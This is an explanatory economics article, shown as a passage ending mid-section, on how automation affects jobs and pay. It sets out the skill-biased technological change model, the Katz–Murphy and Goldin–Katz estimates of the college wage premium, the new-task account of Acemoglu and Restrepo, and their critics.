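# How Automation Creates Higher-Paying Jobs: The Skill-Bias and New-Task Accounts and Their Critics

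## How economists connect machines, jobs and pay

Automation is the use of machines, including software, to do work that people used to do. Economists have long disagreed about how it affects jobs and wages. In 1880 more than 40 percent of American workers were farmers or farm labourers. Today fewer than 2 percent are, and machines do most of the farm work. Deming, Ong and Summers found in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024) that over the same period professional occupations such as manager, engineer, teacher and doctor grew from less than 10 percent of all jobs to about 45 percent. Most of these occupations require a college degree, and their average pay is high.

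Economists have two main explanations of how automation can lead to better-paid work. In one, machines make educated workers more productive, and employers bid up their pay. In the other, new technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Critics answer that neither outcome is guaranteed, and that recent automation has removed work faster than new work has appeared.

### Tasks and the wage bill

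A task is a single unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as reconciling an account. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, reconciles accounts, sends invoices, chases late payers and explains the figures to the owner of the business. If software takes over the reconciling, the occupation of bookkeeper still exists, but its mix of tasks changes. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe all production as a set of tasks. In their example, producing a shirt requires designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, keeping the accounts, and transporting and selling the shirt. Each task can go to labour or to capital (machines and software), and automation moves tasks from labour to capital.

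To gauge how much labour employers want, economists often look at the wage bill, which is total pay to workers. By simple arithmetic,

Wage bill = value added × labour share.

Value added is the worth of what a firm produces minus the cost of the materials and services it bought from others. The labour share is the part of value added that goes to workers. Suppose a workshop adds $1 million of value a year and has a labour share of 60 percent. Its wage bill is $600,000, enough for twelve workers at $50,000 each. A new machine then raises value added to $1.1 million. The wage bill rises to $660,000 if the labour share stays at 60 percent, but falls to $550,000 if the share drops to 50 percent, even though the workshop is more productive. It stays at $600,000 if the share drops to about 54.5 percent. A wage bill of $550,000 could mean eleven workers on their old pay, or all twelve on about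 $45,800.

Economists often measure such changes in log points, which are 100 times the change in a quantity's natural logarithm. For small changes, this is close to the percentage change. A 5 percent rise, for example, is 4.9 log points. Log points are convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. In the workshop, value added rose by 9.5 log points and the labour share fell by 18.2, so the wage bill fell by 8.7.

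### The college premium and the elasticity of substitution

The college premium is the percentage by which college graduates' pay exceeds that of workers without a degree. Researchers usually compare graduates with people whose education ended at high school. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, estimate the premium at 71 percent for 2023, after adjusting for age and race. At that premium, a graduate earns $1,710 a week for every $1,000 earned by a worker with only a high school education. The same gap is about 54 log points, so percentages and log points are not interchangeable for gaps this large.

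The effect of a larger supply of graduates on the premium depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can replace one input with another when their relative price changes. With an elasticity of 2, if graduates' pay rises by 10 percent relative to that of high-school workers, employers cut the ratio of graduates to high-school workers by nearly 20 percent. If this ratio rises by 10 percent in the labour force, graduates' relative pay falls by about 5 percent. It would fall further with a lower elasticity, because employers would have less use for the extra graduates. The elasticity can also change over time. McKay explains in *What happened to the college wage premium?* (2025) that American firms seldom switched away from graduates in the 1970s and 1980s, even as graduates' relative pay climbed, but did so more readily by the 2000s.

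Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8 for the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour. With a value below 1, when labour becomes more expensive relative to machines, its share of costs rises because firms cannot replace enough labour to offset the higher price.

### The lump of labour

The standard reply to people who fear machines is that they wrongly believe there is a fixed amount of work to go round. The British economist David Schloss named this belief the theory of the "lump of labour" in 1891. He was writing chiefly about piece-work, meaning pay by the item, and why trade unionists disliked it. In *Methods of Industrial Remuneration* (third edition, 1898), he describes a dockyard worker who made washers on a boring machine. On piece-work, the man made about twice as many a day as before and felt guilty, saying, "I am taking away the work of another man."

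Schloss thought the guilt was misplaced. In his view, holding back effort so that others can have work is the same mistake as giving up steam ploughs for iron ones, then iron for wooden ones, and finally scratching the ground with one's fingers. Workers may not have held the theory in so crude a form. In *As Common as Ditchwater*, a writer for the economics blog Angry Bear calls it a "mock" theory that Schloss invented. Schloss did have evidence, including a Bradford labourers' union rule that warned members against doing double work and so leaving others unemployed. But he also reported motives that involve no fallacy. Unions had to support their unemployed members, and people desperate for work might accept lower rates and drag down everyone else's.

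Schloss offered little argument beyond the comparison with ploughs. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) give the reasoning that later economists built into their models in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* In this account, consumers can afford more when workers produce more per hour. Because consumers' wants have no limit, they buy more, and employers need labour to make what they buy, so there will always be more work.

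The last step of the argument holds only if the labour share stays steady, because otherwise extra output does not raise demand for labour in the same proportion. The share did hold steady for much of the twentieth century, and the reply to the pessimists described events well enough. Since the early 2000s it has fallen substantially in many industrial countries, and most steeply in the United States, where it fell by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth of its former level. Total pay can still grow when the share falls by that much, but it ends up about a tenth lower than if it had kept pace with output. Schloss distinguished the size of national income from the workers' share of it, and wanted workers to have both the largest possible national income and "a far ampler share" of it.

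A fall so large is also hard to explain with the older model of production, in which machines replace labour smoothly and only up to a point. Autor and colleagues note that the model would require machines to be much better substitutes for labour than most economists believe they are. The fall is easier to explain when work is divided into tasks, because a machine can replace people completely in one task while remaining useless in the next. Between 1920 and 1940, for example, the American telephone monopoly AT&T introduced mechanical switching city by city, and the number of local operators in those cities fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade. Pessimists can therefore reject the lump of labour and still have a case, because the amount of work may grow without limit while machines become the cheaper way to do most of it. How often this happens is an empirical question. Autor and colleagues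 cite studies of firms and industries that link new technology to a falling labour share in many settings, as well as some prominent counterexamples.

### Two accounts and a criticism

Skill-biased technological change raises the productivity of more skilled workers relative to less skilled ones, which increases the relative demand for them. Software that does an engineer's calculations in seconds makes each engineer more valuable to an employer but does little to raise the productivity of an office cleaner. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz describe a race between technology, which adds to the demand for graduates, and education, which adds to the supply. The college premium, or graduates' pay relative to other workers', rises when demand grows faster than supply. In this account, engineers still do the same kind of work, only more productively. The next section sets out the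 formal model.

In the new-task account, the work itself changes. Acemoglu and Restrepo start with two opposing effects of automation. The displacement effect is the fall in labour demand when machines take over tasks that people used to do, and the productivity effect is the rise in labour demand from cheaper production and higher output. Whether or not the two balance, automation on its own always lowers the labour share of the industry that adopts it. The reinstatement effect, which is the extra demand for labour from new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, restores that share. For example, nineteenth-century industry needed machinists, conductors and managers, and computers created work in programming, database design and security. Researchers usually measure new tasks through new work, meaning employment in job titles that a statistical agency has recently added to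 its list of occupations. Autor and colleagues expect new work to pay well because it calls for expertise, the ability to do a task that the market needs and that few people can do. A rare skill that the market doesn't need, such as mastery of an obscure hobby, may earn nothing.

Some of the economists who developed the new-task account are also the best-known critics of recent automation. They accept that new tasks can make up for lost ones, but not that this is bound to happen. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States, displacement of workers from existing tasks was faster between 1987 and 2017 than in the four decades before, and reinstatement through new tasks was weaker. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) extend this argument to AI. They see large potential for AI to create new tasks and extend workers' judgement, but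 argue that misaligned incentives and a widespread ideology in favour of automation may lead to too little investment in such AI.

Deming and colleagues found that the mix of American occupations changed more slowly from 1990 to 2017 than in any earlier period since 1880. This does not contradict the critics, because machines can take over tasks inside an occupation without much changing the number of people who work in it, and the labour share can fall while the mix of occupations stays much the same.

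### Enough jobs, better jobs, and for whom

Arguments about automation often run together three questions that can have different answers.

In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on automation, which recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through the mass job losses that were expected. Those losses did not happen, and a substantially larger share of Americans work now than did then. This is good evidence that automation does not normally cause mass unemployment, but weaker evidence of how machines affected the demand for labour, because women were moving into paid work over the same decades for many other reasons.

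A high employment rate doesn't show that new jobs pay more than the old ones, because a machinist who loses one job and takes another at two-thirds of the pay counts as employed in both. Since 1970, growth in the number of professional jobs, which pay well on average, has fully offset the decline in blue-collar jobs. But some of the jobs that technology creates are outside the professions. Online shopping, for example, added delivery drivers and people who stock shelves and fill orders.

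The workers who lose their jobs may not be the ones who get the new jobs. The United States had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, while the economy as a whole added more than 19 million jobs. Deming and colleagues think AI-assisted online retailers probably contributed to the fall in retail. These totals don't show how many former retail workers moved into better jobs. Autor and colleagues find that new work goes disproportionately to younger and more educated people, even within the same detailed occupation and industry, which is some reason to doubt that displaced workers get it.

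### The American facts to be explained

Most of the research concerns the United States, where any account has to deal with four developments:

- The college premium doubled from 39 percent in 1980 to 79 percent in 2000, by the figures McKay gives, and was slightly lower in 2023.
- Men with only a high-school education have seen their real pay, that is, pay adjusted for prices, drift mostly downwards since 1980.
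- Middle-paid occupations have shrunk as a share of employment, at first while both low-paid and high-paid ones grew and more recently while only the high-paid ones did.
- The labour share has fallen since about 2000, and in the third quarter of 2026 it stood at 53.0 percent, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), reports as the lowest level since its series began in 1947.

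The size of the last decline depends on the data used. In *A new low for American workers*, Crosby (2026) compares a share of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 with 63.9 percent in early 2000, a drop of 11 points. These figures may not be comparable, because the older one comes from a 2017 publication and the Bureau revises its estimates. It has evidently already revised the second-quarter figure upwards, since the record low is now 53.0 percent. Autor and colleagues report a drop of about 6 points, which is the safer number for the years up to 2020, and the share has clearly not recovered since.

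The college premium is a ratio, so it can rise without anybody's pay going up. In *Real Wage Trends, 1979 to 2019*, the Congressional Research Service found that real wages fell among workers with a high-school diploma or less, a group that includes people who never finished high school. Bengali and colleagues look only at those who did finish, and find that their real earnings have changed little since the 1980s when men and women are taken together. Men's earnings fell, while women's rose. During the 1980s and 1990s, the premium rose for both sexes. Among men, college graduates' pay rose while high-school workers' pay fell. Among women, pay rose for both groups, but faster for college graduates.

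## How skill-biased technology raises the pay of educated workers, and what it leaves unexplained

College graduates' share of all hours worked in the United States rose from 13.0 percent in 1963 to 26.3 percent in 1987, according to Katz and Murphy's *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (1992). If employers' demand had stayed the same, graduates' pay would have fallen relative to other workers' pay. Instead, the college premium was higher in 1987 than in 1963, so demand for graduates must have grown faster than their supply. Skill-biased technological change is the usual explanation.

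The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen introduced the idea of a race between technology and education in 1974. Katz and Murphy expressed the race as an equation they could estimate from survey data. Goldin and Katz extended it back to 1914 in their 2008 book *The Race between Education and Technology*, and argued that changes in the pace of schooling had mostly determined the outcome. High schools spread quickly from about 1910, and pay gaps by education narrowed. After about 1980 the supply of graduates grew more slowly, and the gaps widened.

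### The supply-and-demand model

The model treats the whole economy as one producer that uses two kinds of labour, college graduates and everyone else. Let H be the hours that graduates work and L the hours that others work, and let a and b be the productivity of an hour of each. Output, Y, is then

Y = [(aH)^((s − 1)/s) + (bL)^((s − 1)/s)]^(s/(s − 1))

where s is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. If employers compete for workers, each group's wage equals what one more hour of its labour adds to output:

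Graduates' wage = a^((s − 1)/s) × (Y/H)^(1/s)

Others' wage = b^((s − 1)/s) × (Y/L)^(1/s)

Dividing graduates' wage by the others' wage and taking logarithms gives the equation that most of this research uses:

Log college premium = ((s − 1)/s) × log relative productivity − (1/s) × log relative supply

The log college premium is the logarithm of the ratio of the two wages. Relative productivity is a/b, and relative supply is H/L.

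In this model, a larger supply of graduates always lowers the premium, but higher productivity among graduates raises it only if s is greater than 1. When graduates become more productive, an employer needs fewer of them for a given amount of work, but their work also becomes cheaper, so employers want more of it. If s is above 1, the extra demand outweighs the reduction in graduates needed. At 1 the two effects cancel out, and below 1 higher productivity lowers graduates' relative pay. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, report that estimates of s typically fall between 1 and 2.5.

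Suppose s is 1.4, close to Katz and Murphy's estimate, and the relative supply of graduates rises by 20 log points, or about 22 percent. The premium then falls by 20 ÷ 1.4, or about 14 log points, which would take it from its 2023 level of 71 percent to about 48 percent. Each log point of relative productivity adds only 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.29 log points, to the premium. To hold the premium steady, graduates' productivity relative to everyone else's would therefore have to rise by 50 log points, or about 65 percent, to offset a 22 percent rise in their relative numbers.

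The required change in technology depends heavily on s:

| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Fall in the premium when relative supply rises by 20 log points | Rise in relative productivity that would hold the premium steady |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 14 log points | 50 log points |
| 1.62 | 12 log points | 32 log points |
| 2.5 | 8 log points | 13 log points |
| 4 | 5 log points | 7 log points |

Economists often express changes in demand as quantities of labour instead. A 20 log point rise in relative demand means employers would hire 20 log points more graduates, relative to other workers, if the premium stayed the same. Every row of the table is for a demand shift of that size.

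### Why machines might favour educated workers

The equation doesn't explain why graduates should become relatively more productive. *Capital-skill Complementarity and Inequality* (Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues, 2000) proposes that falling equipment prices are a cause. As equipment such as computers and machine tools became cheaper relative to other goods, firms bought more of it. A computer-controlled lathe does the cutting that a machine operator used to do, but someone still has to design the part and write the program. A firm that buys more lathes needs fewer operators for a given output, and its engineers become more valuable. Economists call this capital-skill complementarity. In the model, it occurs only if equipment replaces less educated workers more easily than it replaces graduates.

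This version has an important advantage because economists can measure how much equipment firms own but cannot observe relative productivity directly. Krusell and colleagues found that changes in the measured quantities of capital and labour could alone account for most of the variation in the skill premium over 30 years.

The result has held up in newer data. Maliar, Maliar and Tsener (2020), in *Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality Twenty Years After*, found that the same framework still fit the data very well for 1992 to 2017. Ohanian, Orak and Shen (2021), in *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share*, also found strong evidence that capital and skilled labor remain complements.

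One reason for caution is that the quantity of equipment is partly a matter of judgement, since statisticians have to decide how much better this year's computers are than last year's. Another is that the timing matches only roughly. The relative price of equipment began to fall faster around 1980, just as the premium began to rise sharply, but its fall did not slow until about 2010, a decade after the premium had largely levelled off.

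### What Katz and Murphy found

Katz and Murphy used 25 years of the Current Population Survey, a government survey of American households, with data on about 1.4 million workers between 1963 and 1987. They sorted workers into 320 groups by sex, schooling and years of experience. They measured pay by the weekly wages of steadily employed full-time workers, so that they compared similar people over time. They measured supply by the hours of everyone who had worked.

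They began by asking whether changes in supply alone could explain the changes in pay. If so, the relative pay of the groups that grew fastest should have fallen. The data from 1965 to 1980 were reasonably consistent with that, but in the 1980s the groups that grew fastest also tended to gain the most in pay. This is fairly direct evidence that demand had shifted, and it does not depend on any particular value of s.

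Katz and Murphy then reduced the 320 groups to two, college workers and high-school workers. They split people with some college between the two, because the pay of this group moved partly with each. A worker with some college counted as 0.69 of a high-school graduate and 0.29 of a college graduate. With no direct measure of technology, they assumed that relative demand grew at a steady rate, and estimated

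Log college premium = −0.709 × log relative supply + 0.033 × years + constant

The coefficient on supply is −1/s, so s is about 1.41. Relative supply grew by about 4.5 percent a year on average, which lowered the premium by about 3.2 log points a year, while steady growth in demand raised it by 3.3. These effects nearly cancelled out over the whole period, and the premium moved mainly when supply grew unusually fast or slowly.

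The supply of college graduates grew fastest in the 1970s, when their wage premium fell, and more slowly in the 1980s, when it rose. The premium changed most among young workers. Among people with one to five years of experience, college graduates earned 61 percent more than high-school graduates in 1969, 44 percent more in 1979 and 82 percent more in 1987.

The equation explained 52 percent of the variation in the premium but fit poorly in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Katz and Murphy were sceptical of their estimate of the elasticity, s, because it came from 25 yearly figures that were not independent of one another. They showed that other values of s also fit the data if demand followed a different path. Demand grew fairly steadily if s is between 0.5 and 1, but if s is 4, it slowed sharply in the 1970s and then surged in the 1980s. Judging whether technology sped up in the 1980s therefore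 requires knowing s.

Demand for graduates can rise for reasons other than technology. Consumers might buy more from industries that employ many graduates, or imports might replace goods that less educated workers make. Katz and Murphy found that measured shifts in employment between industries and occupations explained only about a third of the growth in demand. Trade mainly affected people who had not finished high school, and even the large trade deficits of the 1980s had small effects compared with the growth in the supply of educated workers. Most of the growth in demand occurred within industries, which is where the effects of a new technology would appear.

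### The same model over a century

Autor, Goldin and Katz applied the model to the years from 1914 to 2017. They had only four observations before 1963 (1914, 1939, 1949 and 1959) and yearly data from then on. They found that a 10 percent rise in relative supply lowers the premium by about 6 percent, which implies that s is about 1.62. The equation explains almost 95 percent of the variation, but only because they let the growth rate of demand change in 1959 and 1992.

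By their estimates, slower growth in supply did more than faster growth in demand to raise the premium after 1979. Relative supply grew by about 31 log points per decade from 1939 to 1979, but by only about 21 from 1979 to 2017. Dividing the difference by 1.62 implies that the slowdown added about 5.8 log points per decade to the premium's growth. The premium fell by 2.2 log points per decade in the earlier period and rose by 7.2 in the later one, a swing of 9.4. Slower supply growth thus accounts for about 62 percent of the swing, and faster demand growth for the other 38 percent.

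Katz (2025), in the presentation *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, updates the data to 2023 and puts the supply share at about three quarters. The cause was a slowdown in the growth of schooling. Average schooling rose by about 0.8 years per decade of birth among Americans born between 1876 and 1951, but by about 0.3 years among those born between 1951 and 1987.

The model explains less of the recent growth in wage inequality. Rising returns to schooling account for 75 percent of the growth from 1980 to 2000, but only 38 percent from 2000 to 2017, when inequality grew mostly among college graduates. The model uses one average wage for all graduates, so it cannot explain why pay gaps among them widened.

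### The 1990s and the groups that do not fit

If computers raised the pay of educated workers, pay gaps should have kept growing as computers spread. Card and DiNardo (2002) pointed out in *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* that they did not. A quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, and half did by 1997. Yet the gap between workers at the 90th and 10th percentiles of pay rose by 17 percent from 1979 to 1999, and 13 of those points came by 1984. IBM introduced its second-generation office computer, the AT, that year, and the World Wide Web did not yet exist.

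Slower growth in the number of graduates makes the 1990s harder to explain, because it should have kept the premium climbing. When Card and DiNardo re-estimated Katz and Murphy's equation for men up to 1990, they found a supply coefficient of 0.64, close to the original. But the estimate is not very reliable, because adding the years to 1999 cut it to 0.30, which would raise s from about 1.6 to more than 3.

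Defenders of the model replied that demand for educated workers had begun to grow more slowly. In 2008 Autor, Katz and Melissa Kearney made the model fit the data again by letting the demand trend change in 1992, and suggested that computers affect routine and abstract work differently. But the slower trend needs explaining, since computing did not slow down. Autor, Goldin and Katz call the slowdown "puzzling" and accept that a model with only two kinds of worker may not capture the effects of computers and robots well. Other economists suggested that computer technology had become less skill-biased in the 1990s. Card and DiNardo answered that without a separate measure of the bias, this explanation only restates the wage data.

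They also compared groups of workers, using two versions of the theory. In one, technology favours the groups that use computers most. In the other, it raises the price of every kind of skill, and so widens all pay gaps. Several changes since the 1970s fit neither version well:

- **Women and men.** The gap in pay between men and women shrank by about 15 percentage points between 1980 and 1992. A rising price of skill should have widened it. Women did use computers at work more than men, but among college graduates men used them more, and the gap closed there too.
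- **Black and white workers.** Black workers were less likely to use computers and earned less, so both versions imply a wider gap in the 1980s. It stayed roughly stable.
- **Younger and older men.** The college premium nearly doubled among men aged 26 to 35 but rose by only a few log points among men aged 45 to 60.
- **Technical graduates.** Starting salaries in computer science and electrical engineering fell in the 1980s relative to those in the humanities and social sciences.

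Card and Thomas Lemieux showed in 2001 that supply explains the age pattern well if employers cannot easily swap older graduates for younger ones. Graduates then earn a higher premium throughout their careers if their generation has relatively few of them, and the relative supply of graduates grew more slowly in the generations that entered work from the late 1970s onwards. This supports the supply side of the race, but leaves little for an acceleration in technological change to explain.

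Changes in the pay of women and Black workers are weaker evidence against the theory, because other influences on their pay could have offset the effects of technology. Card and DiNardo argued against technology as the single cause of changes in American pay, but thought new technology probably had some effect. Their evidence makes a strong case that computers are not a complete explanation, but a weaker case against the claim that technology raised demand for graduates.

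### Computers and pencils

In 1993, Alan Krueger compared Americans who used a computer at work with similar workers who did not, and found that the computer users earned roughly 10 to 15 percent more. This looked like evidence that computers made workers more productive and that employers paid them accordingly.

In 1997 DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke made a similar comparison using German surveys, which also recorded the other tools people used at work. Workers who used pencils earned a premium similar to that of computer users. Learning to use a pencil can hardly explain higher pay among adults. More likely, pencil users tend to have better-paid jobs, or abilities that the surveys did not record. The same could be true of computer users.

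The pencil result undermines Krueger's comparison as a measure of what computers add to pay, but, as Card and DiNardo acknowledge, it does not refute skill-biased technological change. Computers could raise demand for graduates as a group without creating a pay gap between those who use them and those who don't. If computers make accountants more valuable, for example, firms will compete for accountants in general, and those who still work on paper may benefit too. Economists therefore have to look for the effect in the pay of whole groups, where it is harder to separate from the effects of other changes.

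### Minimum wages and unions

One of those other changes was a fall in the real value of the minimum wage. In 1979 the most common wage among American women with a high-school education was $2.90 an hour, the federal minimum. Over the next five years consumer prices rose 48 percent, while the minimum wage rose only 15 percent. Pay at the bottom could therefore have fallen far behind even without new technology, and most of the rise in inequality took place in those same years. Unions were also losing members.

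Card and DiNardo found that the real minimum wage alone could account for more than 90 percent of the variation in the pay gap between high-paid and low-paid workers from 1973 to 2000. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the minimum wage and the pay gap both changed most in the early 1980s, and anything else that changed sharply then would also fit well. Card and DiNardo also note that the minimum wage cannot explain why the pay gap between men and women narrowed.

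Employers' hiring decisions provide a better argument for the technology explanation. Industries and individual firms shifted towards graduates even as graduates became more expensive. If less educated workers had become cheaper only because the wage floor had dropped, employers should have hired more of them relative to graduates. Autor, Goldin and Katz regard the shift towards graduates as strong evidence that technology was the main cause. The argument is persuasive for the college premium, but it doesn't show how much of the wider growth in inequality came from technology.

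The two explanations are compatible, and economists have often combined them. *Changes in the Wage Structure and Earnings Inequality* (Katz and Autor, 1999) sets out a framework in which supply, demand and institutions such as unions and minimum wages all affect pay. Autor, Goldin and Katz attribute their model's errors for the 1940s and late 1970s largely to unions and government wage policy.

Katz also cites work by Jonathan Vogel, published in 2024, in which adding the minimum wage to the model reduces the estimated slowdown in demand growth for graduates since the 1990s. The original model presumably counted some of the effect of the falling minimum wage in the 1980s as growth in demand for graduates. If so, it overstated how fast demand grew in that decade, and therefore how much growth slowed afterward.

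### Demand for graduates since 2000

Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued in 2016 that demand for skill had begun to fall. O'Mahony, Robinson and Vecchi (2026) summarise their argument in *Working in an Immaterial World*. A new technology can produce a boom and then a bust in demand for cognitive skills. Investment in information technology and software weakened after 2000, and so did demand for highly educated workers. Many graduates then took lower-level jobs, competing with less educated people.

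If this is right, the college premium is a poor guide to the demand for skill. Graduates who take lower-level jobs earn less, but their competition also pushes down the pay of less educated workers, so the ratio between the two groups' pay can stay the same while both earn less.

O'Mahony and colleagues tested the link between technology and pay in the United States, Britain and six other European countries from 1995 to 2019. The graduate pay premium fell in most of them, mainly because the supply of graduates grew. Information technology still raised the relative pay of skilled workers, but no longer by enough to offset the extra supply. These results do not support the idea that technology now generally lowers skilled workers' relative pay.

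The United States may be different. McKay points out that the supply of graduates cannot explain why the American premium stopped rising, because it pushed the premium down about as much in the 1980s as in the 2010s. Slower growth in demand for graduates and easier substitution between them and other workers explain the plateau better. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) suggest in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* that the premium may also have stopped rising because technologies need fewer skilled workers as they age.

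The wage premium for graduates can stay flat while skill bias continues, if demand for graduates grows only about as fast as their supply. *Labor Day 2025* (2025), a critique from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), treats the premium's small rise since 2000 as contrary to the theory's predictions. But the relative supply of graduates kept growing by about 2 percent a year between 1999 and 2017, and Autor, Goldin and Katz estimate that demand grew by about 2.3 percent a year, down from 4.2 percent in the previous two decades. Demand was therefore still shifting towards graduates, though much more slowly than before.

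The college wage premium may have begun to fall since 2022. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín estimate that it fell from 62.6 log points (about 87 percent) in 2022 to 57.5 (about 78 percent) in 2026, according to the abstract in *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. That is a large drop for four years. These levels are not directly comparable with the 71 percent that Bengali and colleagues estimate for 2023, because studies differ in the workers they compare and the adjustments they make.

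Using the usual supply-and-demand accounting, Azar and colleagues find the first sustained drop in relative demand for graduates in a series that goes back to 1914. If s is 1.62, a 5.1 log point fall in the premium means that demand fell unless relative supply grew by more than about 8.3 log points over the four years. That growth would be only slightly faster than the average between 1999 and 2017, so the conclusion depends on accurate recent supply figures and on the choice of s.

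They also find that wage growth slowed more in occupations more exposed to generative AI, and that this accounts for about 28 percent of the fall in the premium. They describe the link as noncausal, and the blog post's author doubts that AI is behind the change. Katz finds that the premium has diverged from his model's predictions since the pandemic. He lists AI, remote work, tight labour markets and inflation as possible causes.

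### Measuring technology by what is left over

Most of these estimates of demand contain no measure of technology. Economists observe pay and supply, choose a value for s, and attribute the rest to demand. Card and DiNardo discuss this problem under the heading "Technology or Tautology?" If any rise in pay that supply cannot explain counts as skill-biased technological change, no pattern of wages could contradict the theory.

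The choice of s also matters a great deal. The Cleveland Fed (2025), the regional central bank in Ohio, allowed for easier substitution between workers with different levels of education and found that graduates' relative productivity had grown far less than earlier studies suggested. This is because holding the premium steady takes less growth in relative productivity when s is higher. As the table above shows, it takes less than a seventh as much with s at 4 as with s at 1.4.

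Francis (2026), in *Specification Searching in the Race between Education and Technology*, shows that the model has done badly at predicting years that economists did not use to build it. Katz and Murphy's version, estimated on data up to 1987, predicts a much larger rise in the premium by 2005 than took place. Goldin and Katz added changes in the demand trend and a special adjustment for 1949, and their version fits well up to 2005. For 2006 to 2023 it predicts another surge, but the premium barely moved. The average premium of those years would have been a more accurate forecast than the model's.

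Francis also estimates that, in Goldin and Katz's preferred equation, relative supply accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in the premium, and the time trend and its changes account for about 80 percent. These estimates fit poorly with the book's argument that demand grew steadily and that changes in supply explain changes in the premium. In the equation, demand grew by 1.5 percent a year before 1959 and 4.4 percent a year from then until 1992.

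The model also has a statistical problem, because two series that both drift over time can appear closely related when neither affects the other. Francis found no reliable long-run relationship between supply and the premium from 1963 to 2023. In year-to-year changes, the estimated effect of supply was −0.05, compared with −0.6 to −0.7 in the original kind of equation, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results count against the model less heavily than the failed forecasts do, because yearly changes in the supply of graduates are small and surveys measure them with error, which tends to hide any real effect. Francis also acknowledges that the tests for a long-run relationship often miss one that exists.

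The best reply to the charge of tautology is to measure technology directly. Krusell and colleagues did this with equipment, and O'Mahony and colleagues with information technology and intangible assets such as research and design. Katz points to studies in which industries and workplaces that invested more in computers, research and new equipment also shifted more towards educated workers. He also cites a study of the arrival of broadband in Norway. Such studies are better evidence than the trend in the wage equation that technology has favoured educated workers. They are less useful for estimating how much of the national premium technology explains.

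### Why less educated workers' pay should have risen

Acemoglu and Autor (2012), reviewing Goldin and Katz's book in *What Does Human Capital Do?*, argue that the framework explains many broad trends but falls short on several recent puzzles. Perhaps the most serious problem is that real pay fell for many less educated workers. Katz and Murphy's own figures show that between 1979 and 1987 real weekly pay fell by 4.0 log points among high-school graduates and by 6.6 among people who had not finished high school. Among male high-school graduates with five years or less of work experience, it fell by almost 20 log points, or about 18 percent.

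The model cannot produce such falls through technical progress. The wage of less educated workers in the model is

Others' wage = b^((s − 1)/s) × (Y/L)^(1/s)

If graduates become more productive, a rises, which raises output per hour of less educated labour, Y/L, and with it the wage of less educated workers. Better engineers, for example, give factory workers better machines and designs to work with. If less educated workers themselves become more productive, b rises, and their wage also rises as long as s is above 1. A growing share of graduates in the workforce raises Y/L too. The only change in technology that lowers the wage of less educated workers is a fall in b, which would mean that they had become worse at their jobs.

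The model also requires implausibly fast progress. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, calculate that if b had stayed constant, graduates' productivity would have had to grow by 11.3 percent a year to produce the rise in the premium between 1963 and 1987. The worked example gives roughly the same figure. With s at 1.4, relative productivity has to grow 2.5 times as fast as relative supply to hold the premium steady, and supply grew by about 4.5 percent a year, so productivity would have had to grow by about 11 percent. Progress that fast would have raised total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, by at least 1.9 percent a year, but it grew by only 1.2 percent.

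As a rough calculation, suppose graduates receive a quarter of all pay. Productivity growth of 11.3 percent a year and relative supply growth of 4.5 percent would then raise Y/L by about 4 percent a year and the wage of less educated workers by nearly 3 percent. Over 24 years, their pay would have roughly doubled. In fact, the real pay of high-school graduates rose by 14 log points, or about 15 percent, all of it before 1979.

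Other forces could have held their pay down, including the falling minimum wage, weaker unions and competition from imports. But the model doesn't include these forces, and they would have had to cancel a very large gain.

Some versions of the model avoid the problem by adding a term for the share of work that goes to graduates. When this share rises, less educated workers become less productive at the margin, and their wage can fall. Card and DiNardo note that other economists have given robots in manufacturing as an example. The change is mathematically equivalent to a fall in b, but less educated workers need not have become worse at their jobs. A machine may have taken over some of the tasks they used to do.

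## What happens to pay when machines take over part of a job

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argue that computers favoured educated workers because computers replace people in tasks that can be written down as a set of rules, and make people more productive at solving problems and at complex communication.

### Routine tasks

A task is routine, in this sense, if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed instructions. Examples include monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and much of the calculating that bookkeepers used to do. A routine task can still be hard for people. Few can add a long column of figures without a mistake, while most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque. Driving and reading handwriting were not routine in 2003, because people can't fully explain how they do them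 and no programmer could write down the rules. Machines now do both, so the division between routine and non-routine tasks fits the computers that firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s better than it fits AI.

Machines had been replacing repetitive manual labour since the Industrial Revolution. In offices, however, technology before the computer created more information for people to process, and the number of clerks grew rapidly in the nineteenth century. Computers also increased the demand for information processing, but they could do the processing themselves.

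A simple model shows what follows for pay:

Output = (routine labour + computers)^(1 − β) × (non-routine labour)^β

Here β is a number between 0 and 1. Adding computers to routine labour means that one can fully replace the other, so routine work cannot pay more than it costs to have a computer do it. As computers get cheaper, pay for routine work falls with their price. Firms then use more computing, which makes non-routine workers more productive. A lawyer with a searchable database, for example, can do better research. If β is one half, halving the price of computing halves the pay for routine work and doubles the pay for non-routine work. Some routine workers switch to non-routine tasks, depending on how good they are at each. Perfect replacement is an extreme assumption, but the argument requires only that computers replace routine labour more easily than non-routine labour.

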